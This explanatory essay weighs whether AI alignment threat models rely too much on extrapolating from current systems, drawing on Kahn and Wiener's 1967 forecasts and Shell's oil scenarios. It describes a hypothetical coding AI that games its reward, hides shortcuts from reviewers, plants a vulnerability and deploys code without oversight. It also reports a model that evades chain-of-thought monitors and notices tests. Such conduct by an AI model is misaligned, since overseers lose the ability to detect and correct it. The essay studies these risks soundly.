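# Do AI alignment threat models rely too much on surprise-free extrapolation from current systems?

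## What the question asks: threat models, training methods and kinds of continuity

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Much of it rests on threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how, and under what conditions, an AI system could come to cause severe harm. People who write threat models have to imagine systems that do not exist yet, and they usually start from current ones. In the 1960s, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener introduced the phrase "surprise-free projection" for a picture of the future built from continuing trends. Such a projection is less surprising than any other single specific picture, but it can still be unlikely because there are so many other possible pictures.

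Critics argue that alignment threat models rely too much on surprise-free extrapolation from current systems, especially the assumption that developers will train future systems much as they train today's. Some defenders reply that planners have no better basis, while others argue that the danger would exist however the systems were developed. To judge between these views, a reader needs to know what a threat model contains, how developers train AI now, and what each side expects to continue.

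### From training to harm

In *Threat Models (AI)*, Quinn and Pfau define a threat model as a story of how a particular risk plays out. Rohin Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, splits the story into two parts. A development model explains how people come to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning a very powerful AI system), and a risk model explains how that system leads to catastrophe. Many accounts have only one of the two. The old picture of a machine that seeks power and resources because it maximises some fixed quantity doesn't explain how anyone would end up building it. A forecast that language models will grow into AGI gives a training method but doesn't explain how the system would cause harm.

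*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind safety plan (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), describes a scenario with both halves. A company trains an AI system to write software from plain-language requests. Human programmers review the code, and the system earns reward according to how many of its pull requests (proposed changes to a program) go into use. The reward is slightly wrong because it depends on deployment, while the company wants good code. Training therefore produces a system that aims at deployment. It writes efficient code with weak tests and cuts corners where reviewers are unlikely to notice. The developers see nothing wrong, so they grow confident, give the system more permissions and watch it less. This gives the system other ways to get changes deployed. It inserts a vulnerability that later lets it deploy code with no oversight, and then deploys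 a large amount of bad code.

Shah and colleagues attribute such a failure to a combination of causes. One is specification gaming, in which the reward itself favours behaviour that the designers do not want. Another is goal misgeneralisation, in which several goals fit the training data equally well and the system acquires the wrong one. The system must also be able to plan. They were least sure about misgeneralisation. In 2025 they had examples of it, but none in which it had produced long-term goals.

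The story depends on the training method mostly at its start, where reinforcement learning rewards the system for deployed changes. A system that learned in some other way would need a different beginning. The later steps, in which confident people relax their supervision of a capable system, would still apply if the system had learned quite differently.

### How developers make a leading system in 2026

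Developers begin with pretraining. A neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, predicts the next token of a text (a word or piece of a word), and an automatic procedure changes the numbers to improve the predictions. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company trained the model, released in September 2026, on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI generated some of the data with its own earlier models.

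A network at this stage continues text fluently but, as *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) explains, may not follow instructions or refuse unsafe requests. So developers train it further on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the network produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The score can come from a second model fitted to human preferences or, in mathematics or programming, from a program that checks the answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives automatic checking as one reason reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning models of 2024–2026.

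Differences within the current training method can matter a good deal. Many developers now add a stage of mid-training on mathematics, science and code between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment called OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement-learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen models but failed entirely on Llama, whose earlier training had lacked such material.

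Before they answer, reasoning models write out intermediate steps and use that text as input for the next steps, as the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) describes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*. Developers can also read this text, called the chain of thought. They typically have one AI agent review the actions and chain of thought of another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). An agent here is a model with access to tools. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) mentions agents that browse the internet, write and run code, and collaborate with other agents.

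This family of methods is the current training paradigm, and it has kept changing. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) dates the shift to trained reasoning and agents to 2024, and reports that the best score on a test of fixing real software bugs rose from 49% that October to 97% in July 2026. Gains increasingly come from work after pretraining, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on an international scientific assessment. The main ingredients are still familiar, though. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

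### Four kinds of continuity

"AI will go on roughly as it has" can mean at least four things, and people who accept one of them may reject another.

Paradigm continuation is the assumption that the current training paradigm will go on producing the most capable systems. The more broadly the paradigm is defined, the less this assumes. Shah and colleagues define it very broadly: more computation and data, learning and search as the ways to exploit them, and better algorithms. Many imaginable successors to language models would still count. If the paradigm means only large neural networks that developers train on text and then by reinforcement learning, the assumption could fail more easily. Suppose a laboratory devises a system that learns continually from its own experience and doesn't need a large collection of human writing. It starts out weaker than the language models, improves steadily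 with computation and overtakes them over several years, and its builders manage to keep it honest and its reasoning readable. The narrow paradigm would have ended, but the other kinds of continuity would hold.

Approximate continuity is the assumption that general capability rises fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort. Shah and colleagues allow for sudden gains so long as these are not too large, too frequent or too general. The assumption could fail inside the current paradigm if, say, 5% more computation took a model from hopeless to expert across most kinds of research. Such a jump would ordinarily be sudden in time as well. But if a chip shortage meant that the extra 5% took two years to assemble, with a slightly better and equally honest model every few months, capability would rise gradually over time even though it rose sharply relative to computation.

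Smoothness in calendar time is a separate matter, and Shah and colleagues decline to assume it, because AI systems may come to do AI research themselves. They borrow a growth model from economics. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, and let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c. Then

dA/dt = θ c^λ A^γ, with γ = 1 + λ − β

where θ is a constant, λ measures the returns to extra research effort, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is larger than β, growth is hyperbolic: it keeps speeding up, and on paper A becomes infinite at a finite date. In the simplest case, λ = 1 and β = 0, every doubling of A costs the same amount of research work, so nothing jumps relative to inputs. But every doubling also doubles the research workforce. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after that six months. Shah and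 colleagues call the model highly simplistic, since real research also has to wait for experiments. It is enough to show that progress can be smooth in effort and explosive in time, with the same paradigm, and if developers are lucky the same safety traits, all the way up.

The remaining assumption, which has no settled name, is that safety-relevant traits such as honesty or readable reasoning carry over from present systems to later ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company replayed 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks with Astra and with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misaligned behaviour and Sol received 73. But OpenAI also found Astra substantially harder to monitor. Its visible reasoning less often contained evidence of misbehaviour, and the model had more control over what that reasoning showed. Behaviour therefore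 improved while monitorability worsened between successive models, without a new paradigm and with no need for a jump in general capability to explain the change.

Both results have limitations. Much of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to do so. The drop in flags is harder to interpret because Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. Still, the loss of readability fits a wider pattern. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make frontier models monitorable and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected.

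Astra also has an unusual design, in which part of the network is a looped transformer that feeds its output back through the same layers without writing it out as text. Safety researchers told Jeremy Kahn that they feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's hidden computation is not substantially larger than GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* treats this reply as having eased the worst fears. OpenAI is also fairly confident that the architecture did not cause the model's greater control over its reasoning. If the loops had been the cause, Astra would still have counted as the current paradigm under Google DeepMind's broad definition. Correctly predicting that the paradigm will last therefore gives very little information about whether anyone will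 be able to read the next model's reasoning.

The four assumptions can fail separately, but they are not independent. A large enough change of paradigm could also change the rate of progress, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, and it might well disrupt the safety traits too. Evidence for one assumption is therefore relevant to the others, but it can't replace direct evidence for them.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

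Aspen Global Change Institute's *Anticipating Global Change Surprises*, an account of a workshop, distinguishes risk, uncertainty and ignorance, terms that suit the AI dispute well. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Under uncertainty, they know what could happen but not how probable it is. Under ignorance, they don't know that the outcome is possible at all. The account opens with Senator Bill Bradley asking a panel of climate scientists what kind of surprises they had in mind. They first answered that nobody can know a surprise in advance, then admitted to having some inklings.

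OpenAI's count of 34 flags in 54,218 tasks comes close to measuring a risk in this sense, at least for more tasks of the same kind. The possibility that something else will replace language models is an uncertainty, because people can describe it but have no agreed way to estimate how likely it is. Ignorance covers the possibilities nobody has thought to describe.

Strictly defined, a surprise is an event that nobody knew of or expected, which puts it in the category of ignorance and makes it impossible to anticipate. Workshop participants found this definition too narrow to be useful and adopted a looser one from the ecologist C. S. Holling, in which a surprise is any case where "perceived reality departs qualitatively from expectations". By this definition, an outcome that some people had described in detail can still surprise everyone who left it out of their plans. Surprises can also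 occur when the evidence is already available. For example, mistaken assumptions about outlying ozone readings delayed the detection of the hole over Antarctica. The participants nonetheless thought that the most significant surprises might fall under ignorance.

A critic who can say what will replace today's training methods has identified an uncertainty, so planners can debate how likely the change is and prepare for it. A threat model can't fairly be faulted for omitting something nobody could have imagined, but we can ask whether the plans based on it leave any slack for surprises.

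### When reliance becomes over-reliance

Every forecast assumes that something will continue, so making that assumption is not itself a mistake. The claim that threat models rely on it too much can be tested only if it means that the people who write them leave the assumption unstated, are too confident in it, or make plans that fail badly when it is false.

Close reading can settle whether a threat model leaves an assumption unstated, and *Threat Model Literature Review* does this for several well-known accounts. It faults Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI for lacking a development model, and praises Ajeya Cotra for being very clear about the assumption that companies will reach transformative AI through pretraining and human feedback. But it also suggests that Cotra's training method may be an unnecessary detail, because anything that yields a competent, creative planner would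 pose a similar threat. An account that names no training method hides an assumption only if some step of its argument fails when a different method is substituted.

Overconfidence is harder to show, because the forecast must include a probability or at least a date. Shah and colleagues write of "the foreseeable future", which is too vague to test, but they also tie their evidence to a five-year horizon ending in 2030, so events could contradict that part of their claim.

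Regret measures how badly a plan fails. It is the loss from following one plan when another would have suited events better. Suppose the company with the coding system relies only on reading its visible reasoning. If the next model schemes without showing it in that reasoning, the regret is the damage that tight limits on its permissions would have prevented, minus the value those limits would have sacrificed. Regret can also differ sharply depending on how a plan's assumptions turn out to be wrong. Shah and colleagues expect their plan to fail gracefully if progress stalls, since the danger would recede too, but they accept that many of its parts would no longer be appropriate if a new paradigm took over. A planner can state an assumption openly and give it a well-calibrated 80% chance of holding, yet still have no fallback for the other 20% of cases.

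## Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free projection and its variations

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, co-founded the Hudson Institute, a policy research centre, in 1961 and turned to forecasting a few years later. In 1967 Kahn and Anthony Wiener, a sociologist at the institute, published a book, *The Year 2000*, and a shorter paper on the same method. The paper appeared in *Toward the Year 2000* (Bell, Bowie and colleagues, 1967), an issue of the journal *Daedalus* on the work of a commission of American scholars. Kahn and Wiener thought that scientists and engineers often overestimated how much new technology would change society, while people who knew cultural history well expected too much to stay the same. They wanted a systematic way to separate what changes from what continues.

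### From trends to a standard world

Kahn and Wiener began with thirteen long-term trends that seemed very likely to last another 33 years, which together they called a "multifold trend". Culture was becoming more worldly, and elites more bourgeois, bureaucratic and meritocratic. Scientific knowledge was accumulating, and societies were turning research and innovation into permanent institutions. Industry was spreading across the world, affluence and leisure were growing, and more people were learning to read and going to school. Population was rising, cities were expanding, and farming, mining and other primary occupations were becoming less important. The capacity for mass destruction was increasing. Change was speeding up, and these trends were reaching more of the world.

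Kahn and Wiener also divided history from 1900 into 33-year periods and asked what a surprise-free projection would have looked like at the start. In 1900 it would have shown a Western-dominated world, with Germany, the United States, Russia and Japan gaining on Britain and France, and almost everyone in the West confident of progress. By 1933 there had been a world war, the fall of five dynasties, the rise of Communism and Fascism, and the Great Depression. By 1966 there had also been a second world war, mass murder, decolonisation and the Cold War. They judged that probably nobody speculating in 1900 or 1933 would have predicted most of this.

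Kahn and Wiener projected numerical baselines for population, literacy, national output, energy and military strength, many with wide ranges. Their projections for American output in 2000 ranged from under $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion, up from $692 billion in 1965.

Kahn and Wiener then built the surprise-free projection from extrapolations that grew continuously out of the world of 1967 and fitted both the multifold trend and expectations at the time. The projection allowed for changes in trends. For example, simply continuing the growth of world population gave about 7.2 billion people in 2000, but they expected growth to slow and projected 6.4 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

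The "standard world" was a fuller and more coherent picture built on this projection. In it, Japan rose for a second time, the newer nations went through much turmoil, and the rich countries became post-industrial, with most people working in services. Kahn and Wiener deliberately left out the upheavals that war, revolution, famine or depression might cause in the older nations. They also left out 10% annual growth in China's economy. They wrote that these were "precisely the kinds of dramatic or surprising events" that had dominated the century so far.

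### The eight variations

Around the standard world Kahn and Wiener placed eight "canonical variations", in three families.

| Family | Kind of world | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| More integrated | Fairly peaceful and prosperous; governments consult, control arms and coordinate policy | Oriented to stability; oriented to development |
| More inward-looking | Almost as peaceful and prosperous, with little arms control or coordination | Communism eroded; democratic morale eroded and Communism somewhat dynamic; Europe or Japan dynamic |
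| Greater disarray | Troubled and violent, but without a large central war | Communism eroded; Communism dynamic and democratic morale somewhat eroded; Europe or Japan dynamic |

The variations change how far governments cooperate and which bloc has momentum, but much else stays fixed. In every world, over the period as a whole, all the major economies and most minor ones keep growing, and population growth continues but usually slows. Trade moves freely by sea except in wartime or a great crisis. The older nations see few frontier changes, all minor, and most never need military force to advance their interests. Kahn and Wiener also used the same growth estimates for the ten largest powers in every variation. They granted that an integrated world might reasonably, though not inevitably, grow faster than one in disarray.

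A surprise-free projection and a few altered versions of it form a baseline with variations. Shell's planners later used a surprise-free scenario too, and some published AI scenarios also consist of a baseline with variations. Comparing the versions can show how much depends on the assumptions that were varied, but not what depends on those held fixed. For example, someone who compared all eight of Kahn and Wiener's variations with the standard world would learn something about arms control but nothing about what happens when a superpower falls apart.

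### The most likely picture can still be improbable

The logic of a surprise-free projection is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the thirteen trends has a 90% chance of continuing and that they are independent. The chance that all of them continue is

0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25

so the projection fails about three times in four, even though every part of it is a good bet. It is still the best single guess. The chance that one particular trend breaks and the other twelve continue is

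0.1 × 0.9¹² ≈ 0.028

which makes the surprise-free projection nine times as likely as any of its nearest rivals. But it has 8,191 rivals in all, because each of the thirteen trends can continue or break.

Thirteen variations, each breaking a different trend, would together cover another 37% of the probability. In the remaining 38% or so, two or more trends break, and a planner who altered one trend at a time would miss those futures.

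Real trends are not independent, and Kahn and Wiener traced theirs to common sources in the secularisation and rationalisation of society. If the trends either all continued or all ended, the chance that every one continued would be 90%. A case in between is more realistic. For example, there might be a 5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all thirteen. If each trend otherwise continues independently with a probability of about 94.7%, its overall chance of continuing is still 90%, and the chance that all thirteen continue is about 47%.

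Dependence of this kind makes the projection more likely to come true but no safer to rely on. The average number of broken trends is still 1.3, but the breaks now tend to come together. All the trends fail at once one time in twenty, which would practically never happen if they were independent. Dependence can also make the projection less likely. For example, a growing capacity for mass destruction raises the chance that a war will interrupt the growth of affluence.

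In a passage of their book that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Kahn and Wiener imagined a thousand things that could happen. The surprise-free projection might have a probability of much less than one in a hundred and still be more likely than each of the other 999. Calling a scenario the most likely one therefore tells us very little about whether to expect it.

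### How the hundred technology forecasts turned out

Kahn and Wiener also listed a hundred technical innovations for the last third of the twentieth century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities judge them. According to Muehlhauser, the experts independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale: 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") and 5 ("What?"). About 45% of the forecasts averaged 2 or better and were counted as accurate.

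The best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many applications for lasers. The worst included human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap defences against ballistic missiles.

Albright grouped the forecasts into nine fields: computers and communication, infrastructure and transport, health, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. About 80% were correct in computers and communication, and no other field did better than about half. Albright attributes this to the technologies behind computing, which were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967. Falling costs let more people experiment and contribute, which kept the trend going. The economist Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, concluded from the futurology of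 the 1960s that electronics was the one extraordinary sector, and that it has misled people into exaggerating how fast everything else is changing.

The two readings are compatible. Extrapolation did well where a measurable trend in capability and cost was driving a field, and poorly where forecasters expected similar progress without such a trend. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained of something similar in 1968. The reviewer found the projections of output and population interesting, but thought the hundred innovations had "no more than amusement value" without the reasoning behind them. People who extrapolate AI capability from computing trends are therefore working in the field with the best record. But Albright's judges scored whether a technology had arrived, which is much easier to predict than how it will behave or what people will do with it.

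The 45% figure also needs careful interpretation. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same list, so we can't tell how obvious the successes were. Many items were vague ("new techniques for keeping physically fit"), and the judges differed greatly in how many they accepted. An innovation that arrived a few years late counted as a miss. The futurist Andy Hines later scored the list alone and got a similar result, judging 49% clearly achieved by 2000 and another 25% close. Albright's explanation of why the computing forecasts did so well also came after the scoring, and it rests on one field outperforming eight others.

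Kahn and Wiener were far too confident, whatever the exact score. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each innovation a great likelihood, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser rejects the gentler reading that "great likelihood" meant something like 65–90%. The book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, described as even-money bets give or take a factor of five. That means probabilities between about 17% and 83%, so Kahn and Wiener must have put the main hundred above 83%. In the *Daedalus* version, they wrote that innovation in the hundred areas would "almost certainly occur", which also supports the higher figure. For comparison, Muehlhauser cites research in which untrained people who said they were 90% sure of their answers to fairly hard questions were right 70–80% of the time.

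### Breaks the set left out, and some it caught

Kahn and Wiener meant their hundred innovations as forecasts, but not their standard world. Muehlhauser accepts that a projection its makers called improbable has not failed just because it didn't come true. A fairer test is whether the real year 2000 resembled the standard world or any of its variations.

Kahn and Wiener projected that in 2000 China would have 1.3 billion people and India 1 billion, and both figures were close to what happened. They also predicted Japan's economic rise and the growing importance of services and computers in rich countries.

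Kahn and Wiener's projection was wrong about the political map. Their table for 2000 includes East Germany, Czechoslovakia and a Soviet Union of 350 million people. The Soviet Union disintegrated in 1991. Time's *A Cosmic Moment* dates the effective end, for the time being, of the world's nuclear nightmares to the same year. Two of the eight variations came closest to the Soviet collapse by including an eroded Communist movement, but that is a much smaller change than the disappearance of one of the two superpowers. Kahn and Wiener also assumed that frontier changes would be few and minor.

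Kahn and Wiener could have known that the Soviet Union might collapse. National Journal's *False Prophets* (1999) recalls that the diplomat George Kennan wrote in 1947 that the Soviet Union carried the seeds of its own decay, and that the historian Robert Conquest warned in 1960 that the regime "must evolve or perish". In the terms of the climate workshop described earlier, Soviet collapse was an uncertainty rather than a matter of ignorance. China is a clearer case, because Kahn and Wiener named 10% annual growth as a surprise but excluded it from the projection and gave it no variation of its own. China's economy then grew at close to that rate through the 1980s and 1990s.

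Kahn and Wiener's expectations about oil are harder to judge. They expected rich societies to depend less on cheap raw materials and saw no desperate shortages coming. The Arab embargo of 1973 and the Iranian revolution made this look badly wrong. The embargo also upset simpler extrapolations. According to researchers at Berkeley Lab, the last official American energy forecast before it had consumption growing by 3.6% a year, as it had for two decades. But many forecasters then extrapolated the shortage itself. As National Journal recounts, oil companies, environmentalists and government analysts came to expect prices as high as $100 a barrel and no return to cheap oil, yet by 1999 oil cost much less in real terms than it had in the late 1970s. A planner who switched from the old trend to the new one in 1979 would therefore have been wrong again.

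Some of the book's errors overstated the danger. It suggested that as many as 50 countries might have access to nuclear weapons by the 1990s, which was 42 too many according to National Journal. The book also went beyond the standard set in places. *The Shape of Tomorrow*, Time's review from when the book was published, reports that Kahn and Wiener treated nuclear war between small states as a real possibility.

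### What Kahn and Wiener claimed for the method

Kahn and Wiener did not expect the standard world to arrive. They wrote in the *Daedalus* paper that it would be very surprising if any 33-year period passed without many political and technological surprises. They wanted a specific picture because, over that long a period, no course of events looks much more likely than another, and an analyst who refuses to choose one has nothing to examine. They suggested that a sceptical reader could use the projection mainly as something to disagree with.

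Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, an extract from the book, defends scenarios as aids to thought rather than as predictive devices. Writing one forces an analyst to deal with details that are easy to skip in abstract discussion. It also works against "carry-over" thinking, in which people picture 2000 as if it were 1965. Kahn concedes that scenarios may help little or not at all with the possibilities they don't focus on. He adds that future events may not come from the list of known possibilities, so "we should expect to go on being surprised".

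In other passages that Muehlhauser collects, Kahn and Wiener warned that the assumption of no great crises becomes "increasingly untenable" beyond the first decade or so. Kahn held that policy should plan for what is more or less predictable and hedge against the rest, and the book recommends deliberately building flexibility into systems and programmes.

Kahn and Wiener still offered to bet small sums, at even odds, that the last third of the twentieth century would hold fewer big surprises than either of the previous thirds. They arguably would have won, since there was no world war or second Great Depression before 2000. But they admitted at the time that they couldn't tell whether their optimism came from something the study had taught them or from having grown too used to its assumptions.

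Readers can overlook such warnings. In a commission discussion that Bell and colleagues printed alongside the paper, Roger Revelle recalled an official 1935 projection that the United States would have 165 million people by 1990. The man in charge had said it would hold only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued, but Revelle said that "everybody bought his prediction, paying no attention to the rider." The population was already 190 million in 1965.

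## How Shell planned for a break in the oil market

Planners at Royal Dutch/Shell, an Anglo-Dutch oil company, learned the scenario method from Kahn in the late 1960s. They began with a baseline and variations much like his, found that managers could not use them, and came to expect a break in the oil trend. The best-known account is by Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*. From 1971 to 1981, Pierre Wack, an economist, ran the part of Shell's planning department that studied the business environment. He was describing his own work more than a decade after the oil crisis that made it famous, and historians and former colleagues have since disputed parts of the story.

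### Four scenarios that managers couldn't use

From 1965 Shell planned six years ahead with a computer system called Unified Planning Machinery, which in effect assumed that existing trends would continue. Oil projects run for much longer than six years, so Shell also asked a dozen of its largest companies and divisions to look 15 years ahead. These studies suggested that the oil market, long oversupplied, would soon have almost no spare capacity and would begin to favour sellers. Shell could hardly plan for such a change using forecasts based on past growth, and in 1971 it experimented with scenarios.

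Wack's team wrote four scenarios. The first was surprise-free and came almost entirely from the old planning system. In the second, the governments of oil-producing countries tripled their tax take and the world economy slowed. In the third, the economy grew only half as fast as in the first, countries put up tariffs, and weak demand held oil prices down. In the fourth, demand shifted from oil to coal and nuclear power.

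The scenarios covered a wide range and each was consistent, but top managers had no idea what to do with them. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, a history based on Shell and British government archives, also finds that the 1971 presentation led to little action. Wack didn't think the managers were afraid of uncertainty, since they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration. But for an oil well they had geological theory, similar rock formations to compare and familiar ways to spread the risk. In the scenarios, growth might be high or low and taxes higher or much higher, and the managers had no way to judge which.

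All four scenarios also assumed that the producing countries would pump as much oil as the world wanted to buy, and this assumption mattered more than anything the planners had varied.

### Why the producers would stop pumping more

The planners next asked how much oil each producing country had in the ground and how much oil money it could usefully spend, which they called its absorptive capacity.

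Iran could spend a great deal, but its oil would not last. The industry would find more oil there than it pumped for about five years, and then reserves would shrink. Under all four scenarios, the number of years that Iran's reserves would last fell rapidly. Wack's team concluded that Iran would stop trying to raise production and try to raise prices instead. "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way," Wack writes.

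The oil companies planned for Saudi Arabia to produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985, which would earn the government far more than it could sensibly spend. It would have to bank the surplus, which would lose value through inflation and devaluations, so leaving the oil in the ground was the better investment.

No country had both ample oil reserves and ample capacity to absorb oil revenue. Wack remarks that if Indonesia, with its large population and great need for funds, had owned Saudi Arabia's reserves, the growth in the surprise-free scenario might have happened.

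Meanwhile, the importing countries were about to need much more oil. Their imports had grown by about one million barrels a day each year, and later by about two million, and the consensus forecast was that the yearly increase would jump again in the mid-1970s. American oil production had peaked, natural gas output levelled off in 1972, and nuclear power was expanding too slowly, so imported oil would have to meet almost all new American demand. Japan's demand for oil was growing by about 20% a year, fast enough to double in under four years.

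The consensus forecast therefore required several governments to act against their own interests for years. Wack calls this kind of fact a predetermined element, meaning an event that has already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet appeared. His example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain can predict that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that.

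### The three-miracles scenario

In September 1972 the planners presented six new scenarios to Shell's top managers, in two families. Wack later thought six was far too many.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| A1 | Oil supply breaks down around 1975, and private companies deal with the shortage |
| A2 | The same break, but governments take charge |
| A3 | The same break with no solution, leading to an energy crisis |
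| B1 | No break, because about ten years of low economic growth hold demand down |
| B2 | No break, because producers make concessions and consumers immediately cut back |
| B3 | No break, because supply rises to meet all the demand that forecasters expected |

The planners chose 1975 because the producers and the companies were due to renegotiate a price agreement that year. They considered the A family of scenarios much more likely. But most managers still expected to keep drilling wells, building refineries and ordering tankers, so the planners wrote the B family to show them what would have to happen for them to be right.

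The planners rejected B1 because a boom was beginning and no government would put up with a decade of high unemployment. Wack admits that B2 was artificial and that the team could not justify it. B3 was business as usual, and they called it the "three-miracles" scenario.

The first miracle was geological. To meet the demand forecast for 1985, Saudi Arabia would have to produce 24 million barrels a day, Africa 13 million, and Alaska and Canada together 6 million. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding sufficient reserves at 30% in each oil province taken alone. Wack says only that the chance of finding them everywhere at once was very small. If there were three provinces and their prospects were independent, it would be

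0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or less than 3%. Independence may be too harsh an assumption, since better drilling technology, for example, would help everywhere. But the chance of success in all three can never be higher than the 30% for one of them.

The second miracle required countries that could not spend their extra income to deplete their oil anyway, to suit their customers. The third required that there be no wars in the region, no natural disasters and no unexpected peaks in demand. In earlier crises some producer had always been able to pump more, but in B3 every well was already in use.

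If we generously give the second and third miracles a 50% chance each, business as usual has a probability of about 0.7% if the oil provinces were independent, and 7.5% if they all succeeded or failed together. Both figures are low, so the argument holds even if the independence assumption is badly wrong.

The argument is weaker in its list of conditions, because multiplying small probabilities proves little if the trend could continue in a way the list leaves out. Shell's planners had at least considered two other ways of avoiding a break, in B1 and B2, but they dismissed both on judgement, without comparable figures.

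### Making the break the baseline

Top managers found the argument persuasive. They extended scenario planning to the central offices and larger operating companies, and decided to warn the governments of the main oil-importing countries. The next layer of managers sat through unusually long meetings and seemed appreciative. Yet over the following months, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios. Wack was shocked. He decided that a well-made document alone would not change what managers did, so his task was to change how they pictured the world.

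For the 1973 scenarios, as Wack tells it, the planners dropped the B family and put the disruption into the surprise-free scenario. They told exploration and production managers to expect to lose most of their concessions, and managers in refining, transport and sales to prepare for a low-growth industry. They still didn't know how far prices would rise or how governments would respond. They also didn't know when the disruption would come, so they simulated an oil shock before, during and after an ordinary recession.

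Many managers still wanted to expand, so the planners added two "phantom" scenarios in which the break came 5 or 15 years late. They considered both illusory and used them to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a break too early. Shell chose these delays because a new facility typically took about 5 years to bring into service and 15 to pay off.

Wack gives no figures for the regret, but a hypothetical refinery that Shell cancelled in 1973 illustrates the reasoning. If the break came at once, cancelling was clearly right. If it came five years late, cancelling was probably still right, because the refinery would have opened just as demand faltered. Shell would have regretted cancelling only if the break came 15 years late, since the refinery would have had time to earn back its cost. A manager could accept this argument without being certain that a break was near.

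The dates in the surviving records are less tidy than in Wack's account. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, reviewed the internal scenario books for *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). A January 1973 book included three scenarios with a break before 1980. A May report included a single scenario of serious strain, described as "an extreme assumption". But "the Rapids", Wack's name for the 1973 set, first appeared in October 1974, according to Jefferson. Shell's planners had certainly described a crisis in advance, but it is harder to establish how firmly they had made it their baseline before the crisis began.

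### What Shell deduced and what it missed

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria went to war with Israel, and Arab producers cut supplies in response to Western support for Israel. Oil prices roughly quadrupled.

Shell rightly expected an oil crisis but got the timing and prices wrong. Turnbull recounts that in October 1971 Shell's chairman warned the British prime minister of a crisis "between ten and twenty-five years from now". A year later the planners were expecting it in 1975. Their prices were also much too low. According to Jefferson, a Shell study of January 1971 included no oil price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, and even the "Energy Crisis" scenario of January 1973 went no higher than $6.15. Jefferson recalls that he privately guessed $10–$12 and that the actual rise was in line with this.

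The planners did not predict the war either. They had argued that without spare capacity any accident could set off a crisis, and Wack compares this to having a house in the Philippines, where typhoons are so frequent that the only uncertainty is when one will hit. This is a fair defence, but it also shows that the achievement was limited. Shell's planners worked out that the system had become fragile without identifying what would break it.

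Shell's planners anticipated the break from facts that others could have used too, such as reserves, populations and import trends. BP gave the British government a similar warning. The Treasury and the Department of Trade and Industry nevertheless expected oil to get cheaper, and the department was still forecasting lower prices in May 1973. The information needed to foresee the oil crisis was therefore available, as it was before the Soviet collapse. Wack's method can find a break only if its causes are already visible. He warned that there are seldom enough predetermined elements to support a single forecast, and that most errors in studying the future come from poor observation rather than poor reasoning.

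People can know that a trend must end without knowing what will follow it. Shell's early scenario work suggested that higher oil prices would favour coal and nuclear power. According to Jefferson, this led the company in 1973 to buy, at great expense, half of Gulf's nuclear business, which had designed a gas-cooled reactor. By 1975 Shell's planners were describing alternative energy programmes as largely "empty words and paper tigers". Shell sold its share back in 1981, having concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably.

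The oil case sets a demanding standard for anyone who argues that today's AI training methods won't last much longer. The critic would have to identify a predetermined element, which means naming something the present trend needs, such as a certain amount of text or electricity, and showing from known quantities that developers won't get it. The fact that earlier methods didn't last is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't meet this standard. Even a critic who met it might not be able to say much about what the next systems would be like.

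### Whether Shell gained from it

In a book marking 40 years of its scenarios, Shell (2013) says the early ones gained it billions of dollars by leading it to sell, or not replace, refineries and other installations. This account may be biased, since Shell was celebrating its own method.

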